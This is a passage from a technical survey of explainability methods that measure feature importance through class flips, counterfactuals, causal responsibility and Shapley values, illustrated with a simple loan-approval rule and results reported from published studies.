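Datta and colleagues also wanted to justify their measure with axioms, as Shapley had done. They began with three:

- **Symmetry:** the influences don't depend on the names of the features or on the names of a feature's values.
- **Dummy:** a feature that never changes the output within the dataset has zero influence.
- **Additivity:** if two models' outputs are added together for every input, the influences add up too.

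They proved that the only measure satisfying all three gives every feature an influence of zero. Two small models show why. Model A approves only people with a home and a job, and model B approves only people with a home and no job. Swapping the labels "job" and "no job" turns A into B, so by symmetry the job feature has the same influence, $c$, in both. Adding their outputs gives a model that approves everyone with a home. The job feature makes no difference in this combined model, so its influence there must be zero. By additivity, that influence is also $2c$, so $c$ must be zero. The general proof works the same way, because any classifier is a sum of models that each approve a single input.

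This doesn't contradict Shapley's theorem, because Shapley's symmetry condition covers only renaming the players, not swapping "present" and "absent". Datta and colleagues remark that such a swap makes little sense in an ordinary game. If we treat having a job as present and having none as absent, the Shapley value of the job is +1/2 in model A and −1/2 in model B, which add up to zero, as they should. Datta and colleagues' symmetry axiom rules out this solution, because it requires the influence to be the same in both models. They note that the problem disappears for the influence of a particular value, such as having a job, rather than the whole feature.

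They therefore replaced additivity with an axiom they call disjoint union. Write $\phi_i(W, L)$ for the influence of feature $i$ in a dataset where the model approves the inputs in $W$ and refuses those in $L$. If $L$ and $L'$ have no inputs in common, then

$$\phi_i(W, L) + \phi_i(W, L') = \phi_i(W, L \cup L'),$$

and the same holds when the approved inputs are split instead. Additivity combines two models' outputs for the same inputs, whereas disjoint union combines one model's outputs for different inputs.

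With this axiom, flip counting is the only possible measure, up to a constant factor. Splitting the dataset repeatedly reduces it to pairs of one approved and one refused input. If the two inputs differ in some feature other than $i$, the pair contains no change to $i$ alone, so $i$ is a dummy and the pair adds nothing to its influence. If they differ only in $i$, symmetry gives every such pair the same influence, whichever feature $i$ is. The total is therefore a constant times the number of these pairs. The formula for $\chi_i$ counts each pair twice, once from each input, which only changes the constant.

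The axioms largely determine this measure. Disjoint union assumes that influence adds up over separate observations, which is close to assuming that it is a count. Symmetry treats the values of a feature as mere names, so a £100 rise in income that flips the class counts the same as a £100,000 rise that flips it. Treating values as names seems reasonable for occupation but less so for income.

For a linear score whose features are spread evenly between 0 and 1, Datta and colleagues proved that ranking features by influence gives the same order as ranking them by absolute weight, as does ranking them by flip distance. But increasing a feature's weight can reduce its influence. Suppose a bank considers only income, spread evenly from 0 to 1, and approves applicants when the weight times income is at least 0.3. With a weight of 0.6, it approves half of all applicants, and replacing an applicant's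 income at random flips the class half the time. With a weight of 3, it approves 90%, and a random replacement flips the class only 18% of the time. Flips are most frequent when incomes are evenly divided between approval and refusal.

### Datasets without matching pairs

Datta and colleagues tested their approach on Google's advertising by running 1,200 simulated browsers, which covered every combination of two genders, three age groups and two languages. They collected 32,451 advertisements. Because an advertisement's frequency is a number rather than a class, they added up differences instead of counting flips. The highest influence of language on any advertisement was 0.167, compared with an average of 0.033. That advertisement was in Spanish and appeared only in browsers set to Spanish. The result is reassuring, but the researchers could choose the dataset and make sure that it contained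 every profile.

Most datasets are much less complete. In *Axiomatic Characterization of Data-Driven Influence Measures for Classification*, Sliwinski, Strobel and Zick (2017) studied 12,156 photographs of happy and sad faces, each of 2,304 pixels. No two photographs differed in only one pixel, so the measure gave every pixel an influence of zero.

If an analyst can run the model on new inputs, the dataset need not contain matching pairs. Datta, Sen and Zick, in *Algorithmic Transparency via Quantitative Input Influence*, replace a feature's value with a random one, $U_i$, drawn from the data, and calculate the probability of a flip:

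$$\iota_i(x) = \Pr\bigl(F(x_{-i}, U_i) \neq F(x)\bigr).$$

This is a flip frequency for one person, and averaging it over everyone gives a global measure. The analyst can also draw the new values from elsewhere. To find out why the model treated two people differently, for example, the analyst could give one the other's values. By a standard bound, about 740 random draws are enough to estimate the probability to within 0.05 of its true value 95% of the time, however large the dataset is.

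Random replacement also distinguishes the features a model uses from those that are only correlated with them. If a removals company's model selects applicants only on their ability to lift heavy weights, it may select few women, but changing an applicant's gender at random won't flip any decisions. However, some of the new inputs are nonsensical. Sliwinski and colleagues give the example of a model for medical records that might have to classify a pregnant man.

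Datta, Sen and Zick tested the measure on Adult, a dataset from the 1994 US census, with a model that predicts whether a person earns more than $50,000 a year. For more than half of the 19,537 people they looked at, no change to a single feature flipped the class, so every feature had an influence of zero.

### Counting changes in counterfactuals

Counterfactuals can change several features at once, so they can exist even for these people. DiCE is a program that generates several varied counterfactuals for the same input. Mothilal and colleagues proposed measuring a feature's importance by the share of these counterfactuals in which its value differs from the original. Albini and colleagues call this counterfactual frequency importance. With $k$ counterfactuals $x^{(1)}, \dots, x^{(k)}$, it is

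$$\Psi_i = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} \mathbf{1}\bigl[x^{(j)}_i \neq x_i\bigr],$$

where the indicator $\mathbf{1}$ is 1 if the two values differ and 0 if they are the same. If eight out of ten counterfactuals change the applicant's income, income has an importance of 0.8.

Counterfactual frequency importance is the share of generated flips that include a change to the feature, whereas flip frequency is the share of changes to the feature that flip the class. A feature can therefore have high counterfactual frequency importance without ever flipping the class on its own, or without having any effect.

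Albini and colleagues show this by adding two unused features to the four-feature rule. The applicant has a value of 1 for all six, and a counterfactual changes the first five to 0. Each of the five gets an importance of 1, or 1/5 in a normalised version that divides the credit among them. But the rule doesn't use the fifth feature, and changing the first alone would have flipped the class.

Generators often make such unnecessary changes, sometimes to keep the counterfactual realistic. In experiments on Adult and two credit datasets, Albini and colleagues used the 100 nearest people in the other class as counterfactuals. Real people differ in many ways that don't affect the model's decision. After Albini and colleagues removed the unnecessary changes, the average rank correlation between the old and new rankings by frequency ranged from 0.77 down to 0.03, which is almost no agreement.

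In *From local counterfactuals to global feature importance*, Alfeo, Zippo and colleagues (2023) test whether each change in a counterfactual is necessary. They take inputs near the decision boundary, find a close counterfactual for each, and restore one feature at a time to its original value. A feature gets credit only if restoring it flips the class back. This test would rightly give the unused fifth feature no credit, but in Albini's counterfactual it would give the other features none either, because restoring any one of them still leaves the applicant refused. The test therefore works best when the counterfactual contains few unnecessary changes.

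A feature's frequency also depends on the generator. The generator in *CounterFlowNet* (Furman, Marszałek and colleagues, 2026) lets users set how strongly it favours counterfactuals that are realistic, close to the original or different in only a few features. Different settings can produce different counterfactuals, and so different frequencies for the same model. Users can also forbid changes to a feature such as age, which then gets a frequency of zero however much the model relies on it.

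### FLEX

*FLEX* (Keshtmand, Nzoyem and Clark, 2025) calculates each feature's change frequency for a single input, for a region of similar inputs and for the whole dataset. It can ignore changes to a numerical feature that are smaller than a chosen fraction of the feature's range, whereas DiCE's own count includes any change beyond a tiny rounding tolerance.

They tested FLEX on 12,316 road accidents in Addis Ababa and 4,269 loan applications. For each dataset, they trained a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees, and used DiCE to generate ten counterfactuals for each of 200 inputs. The table compares some of the loan results with SHAP's global ranking.

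| Feature | Average change frequency | FLEX rank | SHAP rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Credit score | 0.76 | 1 | 1 |
| Loan term | 0.20 | 2 | 2 |
| Loan amount | 0.16 | 3 | 3 |
| Bank assets | 0.08 | joint 4 | 8 |
| Number of dependants | 0.08 | joint 4 | 9 |
| Annual income | 0.06 | 7 | 4 |

The two methods agree on the top three features. Their differences on lower-ranked features probably mean little, because frequencies of 0.06 and 0.08 are close together and vary a lot between applicants. Keshtmand and colleagues raised the size threshold and found that counterfactuals often changed the credit score, but not always by much.

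For the accidents, the driver's experience, the cause of the accident and the type of junction were the top three features in both FLEX and SHAP, but in a different order. The results varied by region. Among accidents in the rain, counterfactuals changed the weather more often than any other feature, but in normal weather they rarely changed it. The correlation between regional and global frequencies was 0.35 for a region of drivers with more than ten years' experience and 0.50 for a region of drivers with less than a year's experience. Each region contained only five accidents, so these correlations are weak evidence about such drivers in general.

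The accident data also show that the frequency of a change does not indicate its direction or the reason for it. In the region of experienced drivers, 42% of the counterfactuals moved the driver out of the most experienced category, and the predicted accident became less severe. Keshtmand and colleagues suggest that experienced drivers may be overconfident, but the pattern could also be a quirk of the model.

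### CID

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2025), in *CID*, use changes that fail to flip the class as well as those that succeed. For each input, they generate 50 of each with DiCE. For each feature, they then estimate how its values are distributed among the successes, $p$, and among the failures, $q$. The feature's importance is

$$d_1(p, q) = 1 - \frac{\int \min(p, q)}{\int \max(p, q)}.$$

The fraction measures how much the two distributions overlap. The importance is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. Suppose the incomes in successful changes are spread evenly between £40,000 and £60,000, and those in failed changes between £20,000 and £50,000. The fraction is 0.2, so income has an importance of 0.8.

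Comparing successes with failures addresses the main weakness of counting changes. If a generator changes an unused feature at random, the feature's values should be similar in both groups, so its importance should be low. With only 50 examples in each group, however, chance differences would probably still give it some importance. Comparing one feature at a time can also miss features that matter only in combination.

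Conti and colleagues tested CID on a diabetes dataset and a heart disease dataset, comparing the four features that CID, DiCE, SHAP and LIME each ranked most important for every patient. On the diabetes data, CID shared between 46% and 57% of its top four with the other methods, which shared between 67% and 84% with one another. CID's agreement with the others is close to chance, because two random choices of four from the dataset's eight features would have two in common on average. Conti and colleagues nevertheless conclude that CID offers a complementary view of the model. For the first patient in the test set, skin thickness and family history stood out while blood glucose showed no clear pattern, which is surprising for a model that predicts diabetes.

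CID did better when Conti and colleagues replaced features with their average values, starting with the most important, and recorded how far the predicted probability of the original class fell. On the diabetes data, CID scored 0.54, compared with 0.13 for SHAP and LIME and 0.05 for DiCE, where higher is better. On the heart data, CID and LIME both scored about 1.8, ahead of SHAP at 1.4 and DiCE at 1.2. An average difference between probabilities can't exceed 1, so the heart scores must be on a different scale from their formula. The test also measures how much the predicted probability changes when features are set to their averages, so it doesn't show that CID is better at finding the features that flip the class.

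## What if only a change to several features flips the class?

For the applicant who has all the features in the four-feature rule, only a default flips the class by itself. Her home also counts in her favour, because without it she would need both the job and the guarantor. But a test that changes one feature at a time gives her home, job and guarantor the same score as a feature the rule ignores. For more than half of the people in Datta, Sen and Zick's test on the Adult data, such a test found no feature that flipped the class.

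### But-for causes and actual causes

Votes raise the same problem. Chockler and Halpern, in *Responsibility and Blame*, compare a candidate who wins 6–5 with one who wins 11–0. In the 6–5 election, each of the six supporters is a but-for cause of the victory, because the candidate would have lost if that person had voted the other way. The 11–0 election has no but-for causes, because changing any one vote would not change the result. But it would be strange to conclude that nobody's vote helped cause the win.

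Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl's definition of an actual cause solves this by letting other things change first; these changes are called a contingency. If five of the eleven voters had switched sides, the result would have been 6–5, and each remaining supporter's vote would have been decisive. Each of the eleven votes is therefore an actual cause.

Mothilal and colleagues apply the definition to classifiers. The applicant's value for feature $i$ is an actual cause of her class if there is a set $W$ of other features, with new values $w$, such that

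$$F(x_{W \leftarrow w}) = F(x) \quad\text{and}\quad F(x_{W \leftarrow w,\; i \leftarrow a}) \neq F(x) \text{ for some value } a.$$

The arrows mean that we replace her values with the new ones. The first condition ensures that the contingency doesn't flip the class by itself. If $W$ is empty, the value is a but-for cause. In the rule, her home is an actual cause because she would still get the loan if she lost her job, but not if she also lost her home. Her job and her guarantor are actual causes too, with the loss of her home as the contingency.

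The full definition has further conditions for events that affect one another. In an example that Chockler and Halpern discuss, Suzy and Billy both throw rocks at a bottle, and Suzy's rock gets there first. Both throws are actual causes in a model that records only who threw, but only Suzy's is if the model also records whose rock hit the bottle. The lending rule is like the first model. It doesn't include any order in which the home satisfied the rule before the job and guarantor did, so all three count as causes.

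Halpern's later paper *A Modification of the Halpern-Pearl Definition of Causality* (2015) proposes a stricter definition, under which a contingency can only hold things at their actual values. The home is then no longer a cause by itself, but the home and the job together are a cause, and so are the home and the guarantor. Halpern accepts that what people ordinarily call a cause is often only part of one under this definition. He also proves that any part of a cause under the stricter definition is a cause under the older ones.

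### Responsibility

Calling every vote an actual cause hides the difference between winning 6–5 and winning 11–0. Chockler and Halpern therefore give each cause a degree of responsibility,

$$\frac{1}{1+k},$$

where $k$ is the smallest number of other changes that must come first. Anything that isn't a cause has a responsibility of 0. A supporter in the 6–5 election has a responsibility of 1. In the 11–0 election five others must switch first, so it is 1/6, and in a 1,001–0 election it would be 1/501. The table gives the responsibilities for the applicant.

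| Feature | What must change first | $k$ | Responsibility |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (no default) | nothing | 0 | 1 |
| $x_2$ (home) | she loses her job or her guarantor | 1 | 1/2 |
| $x_3$ (job) | she loses her home | 1 | 1/2 |
| $x_4$ (guarantor) | she loses her home | 1 | 1/2 |

These numbers add up to 2.5, so they are not shares of a total. They are also rather coarse, because responsibility depends only on the size of the smallest contingency, not on how many contingencies there are. The home has the same responsibility as the job, even though it decides the class three times as often across all 16 possible inputs and has a higher Shapley value.

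Responsibility shows how secure a decision is. Chockler and Halpern suggest using it to check whether a system would keep working if some of its parts failed. If none of an approved applicant's features had a responsibility above 1/3, changing one or two of them could not get her rejected.

### Averaging over replacement values

Responsibility suits features with two values better than features with many. Bertossi (2023), in *Attribution-Scores and Causal Counterfactuals as Explanations in Artificial Intelligence*, describes an 18-year-old who is refused a loan he would have got at 25. His age has a responsibility of 1, and it would still be 1 if 25 were the only age at which he would have got the loan.

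Bertossi, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Causality-based Explanation of Classification Outcomes*, give a similar example. A bank refuses Alice a loan, then finds one customer who is exactly like her except that he was born in Luxembourg, and who got the loan. Her place of birth is a but-for cause of the refusal, but it is a poor explanation, because nearly everyone else who differs from her only in place of birth was refused as well. Their COUNTER score is therefore the probability that a typical replacement value flips the class:

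$$\text{COUNTER}_i(x) = \Pr\bigl(F(x_{-i}, V_i) \neq F(x)\bigr),$$

where $V_i$ is the value of feature $i$ for a random person who matches the applicant on all the other features. If the features are independent, this is the same flip frequency that Datta, Sen and Zick calculate by random replacement.

The RESP score extends COUNTER to cases where several features must change to flip the class. If COUNTER is above zero, RESP equals COUNTER. Otherwise, let $k$ be the smallest number of other features that must be changed before replacing feature $i$ has some chance of flipping the class. RESP is the highest probability of a flip after $k$ such changes, divided by $1+k$. If both values of every feature in the four-feature rule are equally likely, RESP is 1/2 for $x_1$ and 1/4 for each of the others. These scores are half the responsibilities because half of the random replacements give the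 applicant the value she already has.

RESP can rank features oddly because it stops at the smallest contingency. Suppose that replacing one feature flips the class in 1% of draws by itself, and in half of draws after one other change. RESP uses only the 1% and gives the feature 0.01. A second feature that never flips the class by itself, but also does so in half of draws after one other change, gets 0.25.

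### RESP and SHAP on financial data

Bertossi and colleagues compared RESP with SHAP, applied to the class, on credit records that the scoring company FICO released for a public competition. Their model used 23 features and classified 1,020 people in the test set as high risk. Because they allowed at most one other feature to change first, 101 people had no RESP explanation.

They also had to use different populations for the two scores, drawing each feature independently for RESP and using real customers for SHAP. Exact SHAP values are intractable when features are drawn independently. RESP is useless when only real customers are used, because hardly anyone matches the applicant on enough features. By their bound, with 30 features of ten values each and 10,000 customers, a random applicant has at most a 1 in 5,000 chance of a non-zero RESP score, even if eight other features may change first.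 The results therefore reflect the choice of population as well as the choice of score.

The top four features in RESP and SHAP had an average Jaccard similarity of 0.26, which corresponds to fewer than two shared features out of four. Jaccard similarity is the number of features on both lists divided by the number on at least one. Two random lists would share 0.7 features on average. On a second dataset, of card transactions that a model had flagged as fraud, the similarity was 0.22.

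RESP ranked the number of months since the last credit inquiry first more often than any other feature, but SHAP never ranked it first. Bertossi and colleagues attribute SHAP's result to the population of real customers, in which good and bad outcomes were about evenly split at every value of this feature. The feature therefore seemed uninformative alone, and once several other features were fixed, there were no matching customers left to compare. This is probably only part of the explanation, because Lundberg and Lee's approximation of SHAP, which doesn't need matching customers, rarely ranked the feature first either.

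They also compared both scores with an explanation built from the model's own weights. One applicant had a predicted risk of 0.61, above the threshold of 0.5. The weight-based explanation ranked two features of the applicant's repayment history highest. No change to either of them alone would have flipped the class, but raising an external risk estimate from 61 to 81 would have. The explanation ranked that estimate third because it measured only how much the applicant's current values contributed to the prediction.

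### Minimal flipping sets and minimal sufficient sets

We can list the sets of features that flip the class together, instead of giving each feature a number. A set is a flipping set if some change to its features flips the class while all the others stay the same. It is a minimal flipping set if no smaller part of it can do this. For the applicant with all four features, $\{1\}$ is a minimal flipping set. If $x_1$ stays at 1, the class flips only if she loses her home and either her job or her guarantor, so the other minimal flipping sets are $\{2,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$. These three sets are exactly the causes under Halpern's strict definition.

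A set of features is sufficient if keeping their values fixed guarantees the class, whatever happens to the other features. To guarantee approval, $x_1$ must stay at 1, along with either the home or both the job and the guarantor, so the minimal sufficient sets are $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3,4\}$.

We can work out the minimal sufficient sets from the minimal flipping sets, and vice versa. Every sufficient set shares a feature with every flipping set, because otherwise we could hold the sufficient set fixed and still flip the class by changing the flipping set. Conversely, any set that shares a feature with every flipping set is sufficient. If it weren't, some input with the same values on that set would be in the other class, and the features that differ would form a flipping set that shares no feature with it. So the minimal sufficient sets are the sets that share a feature with every minimal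 flipping set but would stop doing so if any feature were removed.

For the rule, a set that meets $\{1\}$ must contain 1. To meet both $\{2,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$, it must also contain either 2 or both 3 and 4, which gives $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3,4\}$. Conversely, a set that meets both $\{1,2\}$ and $\{1,3,4\}$ must contain either 1, or 2 and at least one of 3 and 4, which gives back $\{1\}$, $\{2,3\}$ and $\{2,4\}$.

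*On Relating 'Why?' and 'Why Not?' Explanations* (2020) established this duality for classifiers. In *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026), Létoffé, Huang and Marques-Silva trace it to Raymond Reiter's 1980s work on diagnosing faulty systems. Watson, Gultchin and colleagues give an example from a trained model in *Local Explanations via Necessity and Sufficiency*. A classifier of film reviews wrongly labelled "read book forget movie" as positive. Replacing any one of "read", "forget" or "movie" with "plate" made the label negative. Each of these words is therefore a minimal flipping set, so any sufficient set must contain all three, and the three together were enough to keep the label positive.

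Ignatiev, Stuckey and Marques-Silva (2026), in *On Formal Counterfactual Explanations*, measured how large these sets are. To find a flipping set, they let every feature change, then fix the features one at a time, freeing a feature again if the class can't flip unless that feature changes too. They search for sufficient sets in a similar way, starting with every feature fixed. A solver checks each step exactly, using the whole model, so the results don't depend on sampling. The table covers 3,755 predictions from 21 datasets with 27 features on average.

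| Model | Minimal flipping set: mean / median | Minimal sufficient set: mean / median |
|---|---|---|
| Tree ensembles | 2.0 / 1 | 9.0 / 8 |
| Neural networks | 2.1 / 1 | 19.7 / 15 |

At least half of the predictions could therefore be flipped by changing one feature, while guaranteeing a prediction usually required holding many features fixed. The true share of one-feature flips may be higher, because the search stops at the first minimal set it finds. In the four-feature rule, a search that first tries to hold $x_1$ fixed ends with two features to change, although changing $x_1$ alone would flip the class. The solver also allows any value a feature can take, so some of the changes may be unrealistic. On the same tree ensembles, DiCE's counterfactuals changed 2.3 features on average, and those from Wachter and colleagues' method changed 20.6.

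A flipping set doesn't show which other features have to stay the same. Suppose another applicant has no default and a steady job, but no home and no guarantor. Finding a guarantor would get her the loan as long as she keeps her job and stays out of default, whether or not she buys a home. To find such conditions, Ignatiev and colleagues look for a minimal sufficient set for the new class that includes the changed features. In this example, that set is $\{1,3,4\}$. For the tree ensembles, the average result was two features to change and eight to keep the same.

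### Relevant features

A feature is relevant to a prediction if it appears in some minimal sufficient set. *Logic-Based Explainability in Machine Learning* (2022) states that these are exactly the features that appear in some minimal flipping set. If we remove a feature from a minimal sufficient set, the remaining features no longer guarantee the class, so some minimal flipping set contains none of them. Every flipping set shares at least one feature with every sufficient set, so this one must contain the removed feature. All four features in the rule are relevant, but an unused fifth feature would not be. A relevant feature can still have a SHAP score of zero.

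Bertossi (2020), in *Declarative Approaches to Counterfactual Explanations for Classification*, defines a feature's responsibility as 1 divided by the size of the smallest minimal flipping set that contains it, or 0 if there is none. For the four-feature rule, the responsibilities are again 1, 1/2, 1/2 and 1/2. Responsibility can be hard to calculate, since deciding whether it is above a given level is NP-complete.

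This version can disagree with Chockler and Halpern's when features have many values. Suppose a refused applicant would be approved with a pay rise of £15,000, or with a rise of £5,000 and a guarantor. With the £5,000 rise as the contingency, the missing guarantor is an actual cause of the refusal and has a responsibility of 1/2. But changing income alone can flip the class, so $\{\text{income}\}$ is the only minimal flipping set, and the guarantor counts as irrelevant. Minimal sets depend on which features change, but not on how much. That is a serious omission for this applicant, because a guarantor would reduce the pay rise she needs by £10,000 a year.

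### Necessity and sufficiency as probabilities

The size of the sufficient sets shows how demanding guarantees are. Mothilal and colleagues relax these guarantees into two probabilities. The necessity of a feature value is the probability that changing it flips the class, among inputs that have both the value and the class. Its sufficiency is the probability that the class stays the same when we hold the value fixed and let the other features vary. They base necessity on actual causes in general, though they use only but-for causes when they apply it to counterfactuals.

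Watson and colleagues define sufficiency in much the same way, but they define necessity as the share of inputs in the class that have the value. The table compares the measures for the rule, with all 16 inputs equally likely.

| Feature value | Necessity (Mothilal) | Necessity (Watson) | Sufficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| No default | 1 | 1 | 5/8 |
| Home | 3/4 | 4/5 | 1/2 |
| Job | 1/3 | 3/5 | 3/8 |
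| Guarantor | 1/3 | 3/5 | 3/8 |

For example, four of the 16 inputs have a home and are approved. Losing the home flips the class in three of them, so its necessity is 3/4 by Mothilal and colleagues' definition. One other input is approved without a home, so Watson and colleagues' figure is 4/5, the share of approved inputs that have a home.

The two kinds of necessity can differ far more than this. If 95% of applicants own a phone and the model ignores phones, about 95% of approved applicants will own one. Owning a phone then has a necessity of 0.95 by Watson and colleagues' definition but zero by Mothilal and colleagues', because only the second measures whether losing the feature would change the prediction.

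### Do attributions measure sufficiency?

Mothilal and colleagues argue that counterfactual methods measure necessity, while LIME and SHAP measure sufficiency. The claim about counterfactuals is reasonable, because if a higher income alone would have got an applicant the loan, her low income was necessary for the refusal. Watson and colleagues are equally correct to describe the same counterfactual as a change that is sufficient for approval.

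The claim works less well for LIME. By Mothilal and colleagues' own account, LIME's regression estimates the sufficiency of the actual value minus the sufficiency of the alternative. Suppose we apply it to the class in the four-feature rule and weight all 16 inputs equally. The rule approves half of the inputs with a home and 1/8 of those without, so the home scores 3/8. This equals its flip frequency because owning a home never counts against an applicant, so the difference between the two approval rates is the share of cases in which the home decides the class. The other three features' scores also equal their flip frequencies.

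SHAP is more closely connected to sufficiency. Watson and colleagues prove that when the output is a class, the value function $v(S)$ is the sufficiency of the features in $S$. A feature's Shapley value is then its average gain in sufficiency over all the orders in which features can be added. When a feature is added first, all the others still vary, and its gain measures how far it can secure the class on its own. When it is added last, the others are fixed at the applicant's values, and its gain measures how often the class would flip if only this feature varied. Bertossi and colleagues prove that this last step adds the feature's COUNTER score, divided by the number of features, to its Shapley value.

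Two simple loan rules show how much the last step in the Shapley average can matter. An applicant has a home and a guarantor, and all combinations of the two features are equally likely. Under the rule "home or guarantor", her home is fully sufficient but not necessary, since she could lose it and still get the loan. Under "home and guarantor", it is necessary but has a sufficiency of only 1/2. Its Shapley value is nevertheless lower under "or" (1/8) than under "and" (3/8), so Shapley values don't measure sufficiency. Adding the home first raises the chance of approval by 1/4 under either rule, while adding it last contributes nothing under "or" and 1/2 under "and". This last step makes up half of the average with two features, but 5% with 20.

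## When does a Shapley value count class flips?

SHAP normally divides up the score, but Shapley's formula works with any value function. Suppose we use the class instead of the score, and a single counterfactual $x'$ as the baseline. The value function is then

$$v(S) = F(x_S,\; x'_{N \setminus S}).$$

$v(S)$ is the class of a mixed input that has the applicant's values for the features in $S$ and the counterfactual's values for the rest. If the bank approved the applicant and would have refused the counterfactual, $v(S)$ is 0 (refused) when $S$ is empty and 1 (approved) when $S$ contains every feature.

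To calculate the Shapley values, we start at the counterfactual and restore the applicant's values one feature at a time. A step that leaves the class unchanged contributes 0, and a step that flips it to approval contributes 1. If no step flips the class back to refusal, every order contains exactly one flip, and a feature's Shapley value is the share of orders in which it causes that flip.

Shapley and the economist Martin Shubik proposed this measure for committees in 1954. Voters join the supporters of a bill one by one in a random order, and the voter whose support first secures its passage is pivotal. A voter's Shapley–Shubik index is the share of orders in which that voter is pivotal. Albini and colleagues point out that when the baseline contains several counterfactuals, the class-based Shapley values are the averages of these indices over the counterfactuals.

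In the four-feature rule, if the applicant has a 1 for every feature and the counterfactual has a 0 for every feature, the four features can be restored in 24 orders.

| Feature | Features already restored when it flips the class | Orders | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ (no default) | $x_2$ alone, or any two or all three of the others | 14 of 24 | 7/12 |
| $x_2$ (home) | $x_1$ alone, $x_1$ and $x_3$, or $x_1$ and $x_4$ | 6 of 24 | 3/12 |
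| $x_3$ (job) | $x_1$ and $x_4$ | 2 of 24 | 1/12 |
| $x_4$ (guarantor) | $x_1$ and $x_3$ | 2 of 24 | 1/12 |

For example, the job causes the flip only if $x_1$ and $x_4$ come before it and $x_2$ comes after it. Since $x_1$ and $x_4$ can swap places, this happens in two of the 24 orders. The table has the same combinations that gave the Banzhaf indices of 5/8, 3/8, 1/8 and 1/8, but the Shapley value weights each one by the number of orders that produce it.

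### Flips in both directions

With some models, the class can flip more than once in the same order. Suppose a bank approves anyone who has a guarantor and either a job or no debts. It approves an applicant with a guarantor, a job and a debt, and refuses a counterfactual with none of the three. If we restore the guarantor first, the class flips to approval. Restoring the debt next flips it back to refusal, and restoring the job flips it to approval again.

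A flip to refusal contributes −1, so a feature's Shapley value is now the share of orders in which it flips the class to approval minus the share in which it flips the class to refusal. The guarantor gets 5/6 and the job 1/3. The debt gets −1/6 because it causes a refusal in one of the six orders. The total is still 1. If a feature flips the class both ways, its Shapley value understates how often it causes a flip.

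We could also start at the applicant and move towards the counterfactual. This reverses every order, so the steps, and therefore the Shapley values, change sign but keep their size. For a refused applicant with an approved counterfactual, this direction is usually more natural, because the changes that help her get the loan then have positive values.

### The flip test is one term of the sum

A simple test of importance is to change one feature to its value in the counterfactual, leave the others alone and see whether the class flips. In Shapley's formula, this is the term in which $S$ contains every feature except $i$. Its weight is

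$$\frac{(n-1)!\,0!}{n!} = \frac{1}{n},$$

because each feature comes last in one order out of $n$. Naudot, Ganguly and colleagues (2026), in *Dimensions of Power*, call the result of this test a feature's counterfactual value, and treat it as the simplest of the power indices.

In the four-feature rule, $x_1$ has a Shapley value of 7/12. The term with weight 1/4 contributes 1/4, and the remaining 1/3 comes from orders in which $x_1$ causes the flip before the last position. The home, job and guarantor fail the flip test, so their Shapley values come entirely from earlier positions. The test uses only the counterfactual's value for each feature, so a feature that fails it might still flip the class at some other value.

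If flips go in only one direction, a feature that passes the test always has a higher Shapley value than one that fails. Suppose feature $i$ passes and feature $j$ fails. Without $i$, the class stays at refusal, so $j$ can cause the flip only in an order where $i$ comes before it. If we swap the two features in that order, $i$ causes the flip instead, so $i$ causes the flip in at least as many orders as $j$. Its Shapley value is strictly higher because $i$ always causes the flip when it comes last, and $j$ never does when it comes last. This result depends on computing the Shapley values from the class and a single counterfactual, and on using the same counterfactual in the test.

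The two measures can still differ greatly in size. Suppose the applicant has $x_1 = x_2 = 1$ and the counterfactual has $x_1 = x_2 = 0$, and compare two rules.

| Approval rule | Shapley values of $x_1$ and $x_2$ | Flip test for $x_1$ and $x_2$ |
|---|---|---|
| $x_1$ and $x_2$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 1, 1 |
| $x_1$ or $x_2$ | 1/2, 1/2 | 0, 0 |

The second feature we restore causes the flip under "and", and the first one does under "or". Each feature comes first in half of the orders, so the Shapley values are the same under both rules. But the applicant's position is much less secure under "and", because she would lose the loan if she lost either feature. The flip test detects this difference, but under "or" it gives both features the same result as a feature the bank ignores. Naudot and colleagues prove that the Shapley values can't all be zero if restoring a feature never lowers the value function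 and the function isn't zero everywhere.

Earlier, a home had a Shapley value of 3/8 under "home and guarantor" and 1/8 under "home or guarantor". The difference came from the baseline, which contained all four combinations of the two features. Under "or", the bank refuses only the person with neither. Comparing the applicant with that person gives her home 1/2, and the other three comparisons give it 0, so the average is 1/8. Under "and", the bank also refuses the person who has a guarantor but no home. That person differs from the applicant only in the home, so this comparison now gives the home 1 instead of 0, and the average is 3/8.

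### Counterfactuals as the baseline for SHAP

Researchers first combined SHAP with counterfactual baselines to make its advice more useful. SHAP usually compares every applicant with the same set of people, so an applicant with a new account and no mortgage might learn mainly how she differs from homeowners with old accounts. She would rather know how she differs from people in her own position who got the loan. *Counterfactual Shapley Additive Explanations* (Albini, Long and colleagues, 2022) therefore introduced CF-SHAP, which uses each applicant's counterfactuals as the baseline. In the paper's experiments, these were the 100 most similar people in the training data whom the model put in the other class.

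They illustrate the effect with a two-feature model. When the baseline is the whole training set, the first feature appears to have helped a refused applicant, because her value is better than usual. When the baseline is her counterfactuals, both features count against her, and the first counts more because the score is more sensitive to it near her position.

CF-SHAP also gives a direction of change for each feature. A Shapley value may show that a feature contributed to a refusal without showing whether the applicant should increase or decrease it. CF-SHAP suggests an increase if the feature's average value among the applicant's counterfactuals is higher than her own value, and a decrease if it is lower.

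To test the method, Albini and colleagues simulated people who followed its advice. Each person changed up to a fixed number of the features that had counted most against them, in random proportions, until the class flipped. The researchers measured the total change in quantiles, summed over the features. On two credit datasets and one about wine quality, CF-SHAP's advice required a smaller total change than ordinary SHAP's more often than a larger one, whichever of three common baselines SHAP used. Its advantage tended to grow as people changed more features.

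However, the comparison gave CF-SHAP a direction for each person, while the other methods used the same direction for everyone, based on correlations in the training data. Some of the improvement may therefore come from the directions instead of the Shapley values.

CF-SHAP still divides up the score, so it doesn't count class flips. A feature can get a large value for moving the score from 0.3 to 0.1, even if both scores are below the threshold. In a 2023 paper, Albini and colleagues replaced the score with the predicted class. Every baseline input is in the other class, so the values for an approved applicant always add up to 1.

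This use of the class had precedents in feature attribution, although the 2023 paper describes it as new. In 2016, Datta and colleagues used Shapley values to extend their random-replacement measure from single features to sets. Sliwinski and colleagues explain that the value of a set is the expected effect on the class of replacing all its features at random. The 2023 paper was new in combining the class with a baseline made up entirely of counterfactuals, which makes it possible to compare Shapley values with counts of changed features.

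### When counting changes gives the Shapley value

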